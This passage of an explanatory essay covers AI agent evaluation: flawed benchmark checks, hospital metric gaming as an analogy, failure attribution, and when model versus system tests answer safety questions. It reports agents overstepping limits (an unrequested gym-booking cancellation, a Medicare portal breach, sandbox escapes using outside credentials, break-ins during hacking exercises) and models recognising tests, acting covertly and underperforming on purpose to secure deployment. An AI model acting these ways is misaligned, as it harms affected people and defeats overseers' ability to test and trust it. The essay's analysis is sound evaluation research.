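Cao and colleagues found a case with less room for dispute, in which a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow anyone to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking at the right price, which the customer accepted. The test expected the database to stay unchanged, so the run would have failed if GPT-5 had made this legitimate booking. It passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the booking, before GPT-5 could make it.

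A narrow state check can miss harm too. Setia and colleagues found that a script that checks one place for a stolen file misses it if the agent saves it under another name. In four runs where the instructions named no particular target, the benchmark's scripts detected one of the four harms, while the judge that inspected the environment detected all of them.

### A hospital deadline that may have caused misdiagnosis

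Both kinds of measure can also change the behaviour they measure. In 2004 Medicare shortened its target for giving pneumonia patients their first antibiotics from eight hours after arrival to four. The change had some support, although NEJM Clinician called it inexplicable. *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports a study of nearly 14,000 Medicare patients. Among those who had not already taken antibiotics, 11.6% of those treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of the others.

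The target gave doctors a reason to treat patients before they were sure of the diagnosis. A doctor who waited for more test results could miss the deadline if the patient did have pneumonia, while giving antibiotics to a patient who turned out not to have it did not hurt the hospital's score.

A study led by James Welker compared 255 patients whom emergency doctors at one hospital had diagnosed with pneumonia before the change with 293 diagnosed after it. According to O'Reilly (2008), the share whose diagnosis was correct at admission fell from 45.9% to 33.8%. The average time to the first antibiotic fell only slightly, from 167 minutes to 158.

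In *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, Kanwar, Brar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at another hospital. According to The Hospitalist, the share of patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from about 76% in 2003 to 59% in 2005. Antibiotic use per patient rose, and mortality did not differ significantly.

Two hospitals may not be typical. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits across the US and found little evidence of harm from publishing the scores. National records may be too coarse to reveal mistaken diagnoses, but this finding makes it less likely that the problem was severe everywhere. The accrediting body for US hospitals later relaxed the limit to six hours, according to *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria*.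 The American Academy of Emergency Medicine (2023) rejected the measure altogether, citing inconsistent evidence of benefit and a link with antibiotic overuse.

A developer who rewards an agent for every identity check could create a similar problem. The agent might start asking for a date of birth before answering a question about delivery times, which would raise its score.

### A readmission penalty and a dispute over deaths

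Outcome measures are subject to the same pressure. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where more patients than expected return for another stay within 30 days. At first, the penalties covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital can reduce readmissions by giving better care, but also by treating returning patients without formally admitting them, and a patient who dies at home does not count as a readmission.

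In 2018, Rishi Wadhera and colleagues published an analysis of about eight million Medicare hospital stays. After the penalties began, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than before among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted, which is consistent with the concern that hospitals were turning away people who needed to be admitted.

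Rohan Khera and colleagues disagreed in another 2018 study that used Medicare records. They found that deaths after discharge for heart failure rose from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014, but that the rise began before the programme and did not speed up when the government announced the programme or imposed the penalties. A 2017 study by Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions tended to have slightly better mortality trends, although the correlation was very weak. Harlan Krumholz, who helped develop the readmission measures, co-wrote both studies.

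Both sides agree that more heart-failure patients were dying soon after discharge. They disagree about whether the penalties made an existing trend worse, and the answer depends partly on whether deaths are counted from admission or from discharge. Wadhera's team found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, relative to earlier trends. Deaths in hospital had been falling, so some patients may have died after discharge instead of before it. A hospital's readmission rate should be read alongside its death rate, even though the evidence doesn't establish that the penalties killed patients.

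A shop that grades its refund agent by how few customers write again within a week has the same problem. Customers who give up on a refund they were owed don't write again either, so the shop needs to count them separately.

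## Tracing a failure to one part

A shop that counts unpaid refunds separately will notice when they rise, but its engineers can't tell from the count whether to change the model, its instructions, a tool or a safeguard. Several parts usually contribute to a bad result, and the result alone doesn't show how each one did. Medicine has the same difficulty because many clinicians affect each patient's outcome.

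### One patient, many doctors

An insurer that wants to reward doctors for their patients' results must first assign each patient to a doctor. *Care patterns in Medicare and their implications for pay for performance* (Pham, Schrag and colleagues, 2007) examined the US Medicare claims of 1.79 million patients from 2000 to 2002. In a year, the median patient saw two primary care doctors and five specialists, who worked in four different practices. The study assigned each patient to the doctor they had visited most, but a median of only 35% of a patient's visits were with that doctor. The assigned doctor changed from one year to the next for a third of patients, and at least once over three years for 46%, according to NEJM Clinician.

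In 2023, primary care clinicians handled 53% of the consultations of Medicare patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart failure, and specialists handled the rest, according to *Specialists are central to patient chronic condition care*.

Even when one doctor is clearly in charge, a patient's results reveal little about that doctor. *The Unreliability of Individual Physician “Report Cards”* (Hofer, Hayward and colleagues, 1999) studied 232 doctors and 3,642 of their patients with type 2 diabetes. It scored the doctors on hospital stays, clinic visits, laboratory use and blood sugar control. After adjustment for case mix, differences between doctors explained at most 4% of the variance in any of these measures.

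If doctors account for 4% of the variance, the formula used earlier for general practices gives a reliability of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96/16) = 0.40 for a doctor with 16 such patients, the average in the study. A reliability of 0.80, a common minimum for decisions about individual doctors, requires about 100 patients. At the insurer in the study that employed its own doctors, more than 90% of primary care doctors had fewer than 60.

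Doctors could also improve their scores without treating anyone better. Hofer and colleagues simulated doctors with poor scores for blood sugar control dropping the one to three patients whose blood sugar was highest. The doctors' scores improved dramatically, and even detailed case-mix adjustment did not prevent this.

Scoring doctors in groups bases each score on more patients, but most of the variation still comes from elsewhere. In *Using Consistently Low Performance to Identify Low-Quality Physician Groups*, which covers 890 groups, the physician group explained less than 1% of the variance in diabetic patients' hospital use and about 5% of the variance in whether they had a standard blood test, a process measure.

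An agent's owner has better evidence about a failure than an insurer does, because the trace shows which component acted at each step and engineers can often rerun the task with one thing changed. But the trace shows only what each component did. To find the cause, engineers have to work out what would have happened if a component had acted differently, and they need a rule for choosing among the components that could have prevented the failure.

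### Two definitions of the failing step

Researchers call this task failure attribution, and they have defined the responsible step in two main ways. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it by correction. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. When a run has several decisive mistakes, they choose the earliest:

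responsible step = smallest t such that correcting step t makes the run succeed

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it by inevitability:

responsible step = smallest t such that the run can no longer succeed after step t

They add that a mistake is still recoverable while a later component has the job of catching it. This makes a difference in any system with a verifier. Suppose the online shop has split its refund agent into several components, and a customer returns a kettle that cost $60:

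| Step | What happens | Would correcting this mistake save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lookup component invents a price of $90 | Yes | Yes, if the verifier does its job |
| 2 | The drafting component prepares a $90 refund | No mistake, given what it received | Yes, if the verifier does its job |
| 3 | The verifier, which should compare the amount with the order, approves it | Yes | No |
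| 4 | The payment tool pays $90 | No mistake, given the approval | No |

In the same run, the failure is attributed to the lookup component under Zhang's definition and to the verifier under Chen's. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the verifier in a similar example, where one component invents a fact and the verifier misses it.

Their answer depends on what the verifier was assigned to do as well as on what happened. If nobody had asked the verifier to compare amounts, the run would have been beyond recovery at step 1, and the lookup component would be at fault under both definitions.

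How much each step contributed to the failure also depends on how often the verifier usually catches wrong amounts, because a model's later behaviour is partly random. If the verifier catches 90% of them, the invented price at step 1 lowers the chance of a correct refund from nearly 100% to 90%, and the missed check lowers it from 90% to zero. If the verifier catches only 10%, step 1 does most of the damage, lowering the chance from nearly 100% to 10%.

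*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a different rule. For each failed attempt to fix a software bug, it records the earliest stage that went wrong, such as finding the right file or writing the change. The paper calls this a convention, meant to keep a failed test at the end from hiding an earlier error.

### Dividing the blame

Correcting either fault would have prevented the shop from overpaying, so the run alone gives no reason to split the blame between the two components 50/50 rather than 80/20.

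When correcting either of two faults would save the run, a rule can still divide the blame between them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates Shapley values, from game theory, for steps that interact. A fault's Shapley value is the average of what its correction adds when the faults are corrected one at a time, in every possible order. In this case, the first correction saves the run and the second adds nothing, so each fault gets half of the blame.

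Now suppose a second verifier also misses the wrong price. Correcting any one of the three faults would have prevented the failure, so each gets a third of the blame. The lookup component's share falls from a half to a third, although it did the same thing as before. The rule is consistent, but it is one convention among several. Zhang's rule assigns all the blame to the lookup component, and Chen's assigns it all to the last verifier that could have stopped the payment.

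The opposite problem arises when either of two faults would be enough to ruin the run. If the agent sends the wrong refund amount to the wrong account, correcting only one of these mistakes still leaves a failed refund, so the run has no decisive mistake by Zhang's definition.

Replaying a run can also make a harmless step look responsible by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step in a failed run, rerunning the later steps each time, and holds the step responsible if at least one rerun succeeds. If each rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding whatever the replacement, a harmless step tested with five replacements will be blamed about two-thirds of the time.

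When deciding what to fix, an engineer gains more from finding an easy correction that would also prevent other failures than from dividing the blame among components. For example, a better verifier might catch wrong amounts from several sources, while a better lookup component would also give customers correct answers about prices.

### How often experts and models find the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. At best, language models identified the correct agent in 53.5% of runs and the correct step in 14.2%.

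Part of the difficulty was that the Who&When traces contain what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete traces and a way to rerun them. Agreement between their experts' first labels was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

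| Evidence available to the model | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The models with these scores were also given the correct answer to the original task. Without it, models given the complete trace scored 59.1% and 26.1%. An owner investigating a live failure may well not have the correct answer.

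Complete traces clearly help, so a team should save what each component received as well as what it produced. The gain from replay is only about seven runs out of 220, which could be due to chance. The models that Chen and colleagues tested are also old, and later methods do better. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Liao, Zhai and colleagues raised the best step scores on the two parts of Who&When by 3.45 and 4.40 points. Their method traces how an error spreads from step to step and then asks a model whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning anything.

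However, a model that disagrees with the label may not be wrong. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepted starting with code. They saw the failure begin at different points because they had different ideas of a correct run.

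The researchers conclude that models do much better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested. Several answers sampled from a model matched the range of expert opinion well. Results should improve somewhat when a model gets several attempts and more than one answer counts as right. Still, the experts' disagreement is a good reason not to treat a single label as the truth.

### High scores without a diagnosis

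Two audits from October 2026 found that a method can score high on some of these benchmarks without understanding the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step as the cause, regardless of what happened in the run. On three sets of failures from τ-bench, which simulates shop and airline customers, this rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. None of the other methods they tested did as well on those sets.

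The rule works because most of these agents failed by giving up. An agent that transfers a customer to an employee without paying a refund fails the test, but the refund is still possible, so no step made failure inevitable. The labels mark the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures by one model and found that only 66 contained a step that put success out of reach. The share was 36% in the airline tasks and 2% in the shop tasks. When they scored only failures with such a step, always blaming the last step did little better than chance.

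A model's score also depends on whether its instructions include the labelling convention. One model judge chose the step labelled as decisive in 41% of a set of airline failures. When the researchers added an instruction that giving up counted as the decisive step, its score rose to 85%. Many of its earlier errors apparently came from using a different definition of the decisive step rather than from misreading the runs.

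Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a different shortcut in benchmarks where researchers insert errors on purpose. In Who&When Pro, a later benchmark than the original Who&When, they trained a simple classifier to read each step of the agent's reasoning without seeing the rest of the run. It found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs in the two systems that recorded reasoning. In one of those systems, GPT-4.1 read whole runs and found the faulty step in 58.8% of them.

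In the same system, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on the labels learned to rely on this and scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9 points.

Inserted errors may therefore be a poor guide to natural ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the words of the current step each found 50.3% of the errors. But the classifier found more of the inserted errors (65.7% to 48.1%) and far fewer of the natural ones (20.0% to 54.5%). A team choosing by overall score would have no reason to prefer GPT-4.1, even though it was much better at finding natural errors, the kind the team's own agent will make.

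Naagarajan and Streif note that on other data, several published methods clearly beat simple position rules, in the best case by a factor of about three.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests a diagnosis by acting on it instead of comparing it with a label. The test takes place in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the simulation to the moment before that step, carry out the replacement and let the original agent continue. They do this five times and count the successes.

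To remove luck, they also replay the agent's original action five times from the same point:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The highest score among 13 models across 62 failures was 51.3 points, with a plausible range of 40 to 63. No difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the study does not establish which model is best. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because some of them combined several independent mistakes.

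A failure can sometimes be fixed at more than one step, so a benchmark that counts only one step as correct can mark a working fix wrong. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the automatic check faulted only the email to the customer. Nine models proposed a new email at step 43, and the run then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original email. Two other models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, and the run then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none.

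Comparing the results with those of the original action also shows when advice is harmful. When one model changed a refund at step 42 of the same run, the agent failed all five times, but it succeeded three times with the original refund.

This method avoids the argument over definitions, but it answers only the narrower question of whether changing a step can repair the run. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund can repair the run, so the score does not show which step caused the failure. They say that a study of causes would still need labels.

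Choosing which step to blame by its position works badly. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to choose the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. The model also did worse at preventing failures than at explaining them afterwards. It scored 45.2 when it knew that a run had failed, but 30.6 when it watched the run live and could intervene once before an irreversible action. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

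The results come from one simulated business, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, because replay can't show whether a repair worked if the run often succeeds without it. A failure that happens once in fifty conversations, such as skipping the identity check, would rarely be included.

To repair the agent rather than a single run, a shop has to change an instruction, a tool or a model, then check over many new runs that this kind of failure has become rarer and that nothing else has got worse. It can't restore a real customer's account to step 39 and try again.

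### What an overall score can hide

Engineers can avoid some of this detective work by testing each part separately. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, did so for an agent that takes food and drink orders. They wrote 238 tests, nearly all for individual parts of the software around the model. The 225 tests of individual parts don't call the model and take 2.4 seconds in total, so the company can run them after every change to the code. To see whether the tests could locate a fault, they damaged one part at a time:

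| Damage | Change in overall pass rate (points) | Change in that part's own tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests never rejected | −1.7 | −36.4 |
| Signals of the customer's intent removed | −4.2 | −25.0 |
| Escalation switched off | −4.6 | −50.0 |
| Security scan allows everything | −5.0 | −63.2 |
| Customer's wording no longer standardised | −5.9 | −80.0 |
| Requests no longer split into sub-goals | −5.9 | −90.9 |
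| Customer's words no longer matched to the catalogue | −26.5 | −95.2 |

In the first six rows, the overall rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the damaged part's score on its own tests fell by 25 to 91 points. The last fault had a larger effect because many other parts depend on identifying which product the customer means.

Averaging helps explain the contrast, because only 11 of the 238 tests in the overall rate concern out-of-scope requests. Four of those 11 failed after the damage, which is 36% of the out-of-scope tests but only 1.7% of all tests. The overall rate also doesn't measure the share of customers who got the right order, so the experiment doesn't show how much an end-to-end score would have changed.

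Zhang, Wang and Lei acknowledge that breaking a part should make its own tests fail. The more useful finding is that most other tests kept passing. The damaged part's tests were the worst affected in five of the seven cases and among the three worst in all seven, so an engineer would have known where to look.

An end-to-end score can hide a fault in a part that few tasks use. If only 2% of orders need a particular tool, breaking it can lower the success rate by at most 2 percentage points. A fault in a part that most tasks need is hard to miss. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports tests with faults in the connection between agents and their tools. Even among tasks that agents completed both with and without the faults, the average score fell from 8.26 to 3.53. An agent's owner would notice such a drop at once but would still have to find out which connection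 had failed.

Component tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for. After its developers tightened a rule against placing unconfirmed orders, the same ordering agent failed in real use to place about half of the orders that customers had confirmed. The part responsible had no tests, and an LLM judge's overall score for the conversations barely moved. People found the fault by reading the conversations. A count of confirmations that led to no order would presumably have exposed the fault much sooner, though it would not have identified the line of code responsible.

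Zhang, Wang and Lei also recreated two older faults that the developers had already fixed, and neither made any test fail. Their system marks a part without tests as "uncovered" instead of giving it a perfect score, and it had marked the part that handles confirmations this way. But this label can't reveal a gap in a part that already has some tests, as the two older faults show.

### Two incidents outside the laboratory

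In September 2025 Anthropic published a post-mortem on three infrastructure faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Then a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Neither the fault nor the change would have caused this alone, so dividing the blame between them would again require a convention. Another fault disrupted how some servers chose the next piece of text, so people writing in English occasionally got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

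Users got worse answers because of faults in the software and hardware settings used to run the model. The trained network had not changed. Anthropic also said its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The post-mortem therefore supports attributing the bad answers to infrastructure, and the delay in finding the cause partly to monitoring. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from the answers alone, because a badly trained model can make the same mistakes.

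The breach of a Medicare data portal in Australia, where Medicare is the public health insurance scheme, is harder to trace to one part. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, an OpenAI agent breached the portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

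These facts show that the agent went where it should not have gone, but not whether the model or its permissions were at fault. The model may have ignored a clear limit, or its harness may have given it access and instructions that made the breach likely. The portal's defences also failed to keep the agent out. If the breach required all of these failures, correcting any one would have prevented it. Engineers would need the trace, the agent's instructions and a list of its permissions to tell which failures contributed.

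The three-month delay is a separate failure, and no test of the model's behaviour in June could explain it. If OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm, the company needs better monitoring. If it did, the fault lies with whoever decided when to tell the government.

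## Which safety questions each kind of test can answer

Testing the model might have revealed the risk of the Medicare breach if the model was at fault, but not if its permissions were. Developers have to choose their tests before they know which kind of failure they will face, and researchers disagree about how much developers can learn from testing the model.

### Is safety a property of the model?

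In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. Their main concern is misuse, and their clearest example is phishing. Suppose two people ask a model for an email telling staff that a deadline is close and that they must click a link. One link leads to a timetable and the other to a page that steals passwords. The model gets the same request from both and sees neither page, so any rule it follows must either allow both emails or refuse both.

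They see the same problem with bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about ordinary biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and in account monitoring, where an analyst can judge hundreds of requests together.

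One can accept most of this and still hold that safety is sometimes a property of the model in a practical sense, because changing the model is sometimes the best way to prevent a harm. In other cases, it is better to change the system or its surroundings. On this view, a general rule favoring either level is unhelpful, and developers have to decide case by case.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position in a footnote. They initially listed nude images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their argument, but withdrew that exception because a model can't know whether the subject consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nudes, because this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write emails would.

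The trade-off can be written as a formula. If a share q of some type of request is malicious, each malicious request would cause additional harm H, and each honest one is worth B, then refusing them all is better when:

q × H > (1 − q) × B

Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a phisher, who would use it to do $100 of harm they couldn't otherwise do. If each honest email is worth $1, refusing all 1,000 requests prevents $100 of harm and costs honest users $999. If the harm were $10,000 instead, refusing would prevent about ten times as much as it cost, even though the model would know no more about the user.

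The dispute is therefore partly about two different questions. Because the model lacks context, testing it can reveal only so much about harm, but that lack doesn't show that changing the model is a bad way to prevent harm.

H has grown since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor thought that models added little to biological risk because the information was already online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Agents also see more context than chatbots did. An agent that writes an email and builds the web page it links to can tell where the link leads, although an attacker can still split the work between sessions.

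How Anthropic handles this risk also supports part of the original argument. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the classifiers that screen requests to Fable block most biology research tasks. This is close to the blanket refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Organisations that need such help can apply for access to Mythos, and their applications show who is asking and why, which is context that the model lacks.

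### Three cases

Some outputs are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Narayanan and Kapoor give sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text as examples. For such outputs, a test of the model comes close to measuring the harm itself. If a model reproduces pages of a protected novel in 3 of 1,000 attempts, the tester has counted three instances of the harm. The rate in real use also depends on how often people ask for such text and whether a filter catches it.

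For an agent that can make payments, the model's behaviour is only one factor:

expected loss per impostor = P(model requests the refund) × P(system allows it) × amount paid

Suppose the model requests a refund for 2% of impostors. At a shop with a $5,000 refund limit and no lock on the refund tool, the expected loss is up to $100 per impostor. At a shop with a $60 limit and a lock that stops 99% of these requests, the expected loss is up to about one cent. The model has the same score at both shops, but the maximum expected loss is more than 8,000 times higher at the first.

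*AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent's permissions mattered in this way. An Australian asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check whether it had permission to cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user had not asked for this, and the agent could not restore the booking. A test of the model might have revealed a tendency to take such unrequested actions, but only an examination of the booking system would have revealed that the cancellation could succeed.

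Safety is hardest to evaluate when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model in any harness, remove its safeguards or train it further. The developer can't test the eventual system because it doesn't exist yet and will belong to someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies fully here, since the harm will depend on circumstances that nobody knows at release, but the model is the only thing available to test.

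A high refusal rate is weak evidence of safety, because users can train a model to stop refusing. Developers learn more by testing what the model can do after someone has tried hard to remove its restraint and has given it good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would compare the result with what people can already do using existing models and other technology. By this standard, they judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in making intimate images without consent.

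### When a test of the model is enough

A model test can answer a safety question when the behaviour is known to lead to harm in only a few steps, as with memorised text. For the refund agent, more steps separate a skipped identity check from a stolen refund, and the skipped check can't lead to a stolen refund if the refund tool is locked.

A model test can also be enough if its result holds in every harness the model is likely to run in. This condition is hard to meet because, as the harness experiments described earlier showed, a harness can make a model either safer or less safe. The tester has to vary the tools, instructions and memory, and rely on the worst result instead of the average. A company that will only ever use one harness may as well test the whole system.

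Model tests can also support claims that a model is unable to do something. If a model can't carry out an attack with strong tools, no safeguards and expert help, it probably can't do so in a weaker harness either. This assumes that the tester's set-up is about as good as any attacker's. Because that is rarely certain, the model should fall short by a wide margin. In the results that Hu and colleagues collected, changing only the harness changed one model's score on a bug-fixing test by 19.4 points, so a shortfall of two or three points would be weak evidence of inability.

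The tester also has to consider how many attempts an attacker can make. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts may look incapable in a test with 20 runs, because about 82% of such tests would produce no successes. An attacker who can make 500 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tests alone often can't show that the newest models are unable to do something. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates leading models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that METR had not seen any public model solve. But it misread some subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need harder ones. It still judged, partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos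 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

METR (2026) was similarly cautious about Mythos 5.2 in November. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. For a broader picture of how far AI has automated research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to a separate assessment that used much more internal information. API access gives direct evidence of a model's ability to do research, but not of its effect on a company's research.

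The last condition is that the harm is too grave to wait for outcome data, as when a model might help people make biological weapons. If a release would bring benefits worth $1 billion but might lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the developer should hold the model back if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. A worrying model test can be enough to show that the chance is that high.

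When the potential harm is catastrophic, a model test may be enough to stop a release but not to approve one. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent, realistic trials without a failure, and no laboratory can run realistic trials of a catastrophe.

### When the system needs its own test

Safeguards outside the model are the most obvious reason to test the whole system. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but a test of Mythos does not show how often Fable will help with a cyberattack. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology).

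The safeguards also change independently of the model's abilities. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. This could mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or some of each. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but a count of blocked requests can't establish that. To find out, testers would have to send both versions the same requests, already knowing which were harmful.

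A second reason is that combining parts can change how each one behaves. A third is that permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. If a shop raises its agent's refund limit from $60 to $5,000, a mistake by the same model can cost the shop far more, but rerunning the old model test would not show the added risk.

The fourth reason is that people may rely on the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor left harms from wrong legal or medical advice out of their argument, and thought that studying models made sense for those harms. The medical advice experiment described earlier suggests otherwise, because people using the models did far worse than the models alone.

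| Situation | Evidence to rely on | What that evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A short, established link joins the output to the harm | Model test | How often people will ask for the output, or whether a filter will stop it |
| The result holds in all plausible harnesses | Model test in several harnesses | What happens in a harness that nobody included |
| The model lacks the ability by a wide margin | Model test with strong tools and no safeguards | Whether the model hid an ability, or whether a later harness will supply what it lacked |
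| The harm is too grave to wait for | Model test, as grounds for stopping a release | That a release would be safe |
| Safeguards sit outside the model | System test | What the model would do if someone got past the safeguards |
| The parts, or several agents, affect one another | System test | How a different combination would behave |
| Permissions set the severity | System test and direct tests of the permissions | What happens after someone widens the permissions |
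| People act on the answers | Study of real users | How they will respond to the next model |

Most deployed agents meet several of these conditions at once. Lu and Bengio sorted ten kinds of failure from AI incidents in 2026 by where each mainly arose. They placed two in the model (cheating on the specified goal, and deception), five in the surrounding system, and three in both. A developer who had tested only the models would have had no evidence about the five in the surrounding system. These categories come from a handful of incidents, and the counts don't measure how often each failure occurs.

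In one set of these incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that had been mistakenly connected to the internet. An older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. Both had been told that they had no internet access, so the difference in behaviour may well come from the models, although two runs are too few to be sure.

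### When the model suspects a test

All of these tests rely on the model behaving as it would in use. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some act differently as a result.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of test scenarios. It misbehaves at rate a in those it recognises and at rate b in the rest:

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model recognises 90% of scenarios as tests and misbehaves in 3% of all scenarios. If recognition makes no difference, the model also misbehaves in 3% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise. But if it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, that rate is 30%. Running more scenarios of the same kind won't narrow this range.

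Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Suppose an older model recognises half of its tests and a newer one recognises 90%. If both behave perfectly in the tests they recognise and misbehave in 30% of the others, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 15% and 3%. The newer model appears five times as safe, but it would behave no better than the older one in a situation it believed was real.

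Pogorelec reports that in tests of whether models would go beyond the limits of a sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

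These rates weaken, but don't refute, the inference that the model would go outside its limits equally rarely in real use. Considering that a situation might be a test is different from believing it, and the 96% comes from a different set of tests. For recognition alone to explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%, it would have to prevent about 92% of the misbehaviour that would otherwise occur. That would be a very large effect, but the published rates don't rule it out.

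A third figure, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, seems more relevant. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the 3.1%.

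Researchers can measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by editing the reasoning in its transcript. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which a model acted covertly more often after researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, and less often after they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. Awareness of the test therefore affected the model's behaviour but did not fully explain it. The speaker suggested that removing the visible reasoning may leave some of the model's awareness intact.

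A model that recognizes a test may deliberately do badly, so recognition can also undermine claims that a model is unable to do something. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The model mentioned Apollo and METR in its reasoning, took covert actions, and underperformed on purpose so that its developers would still deploy it.

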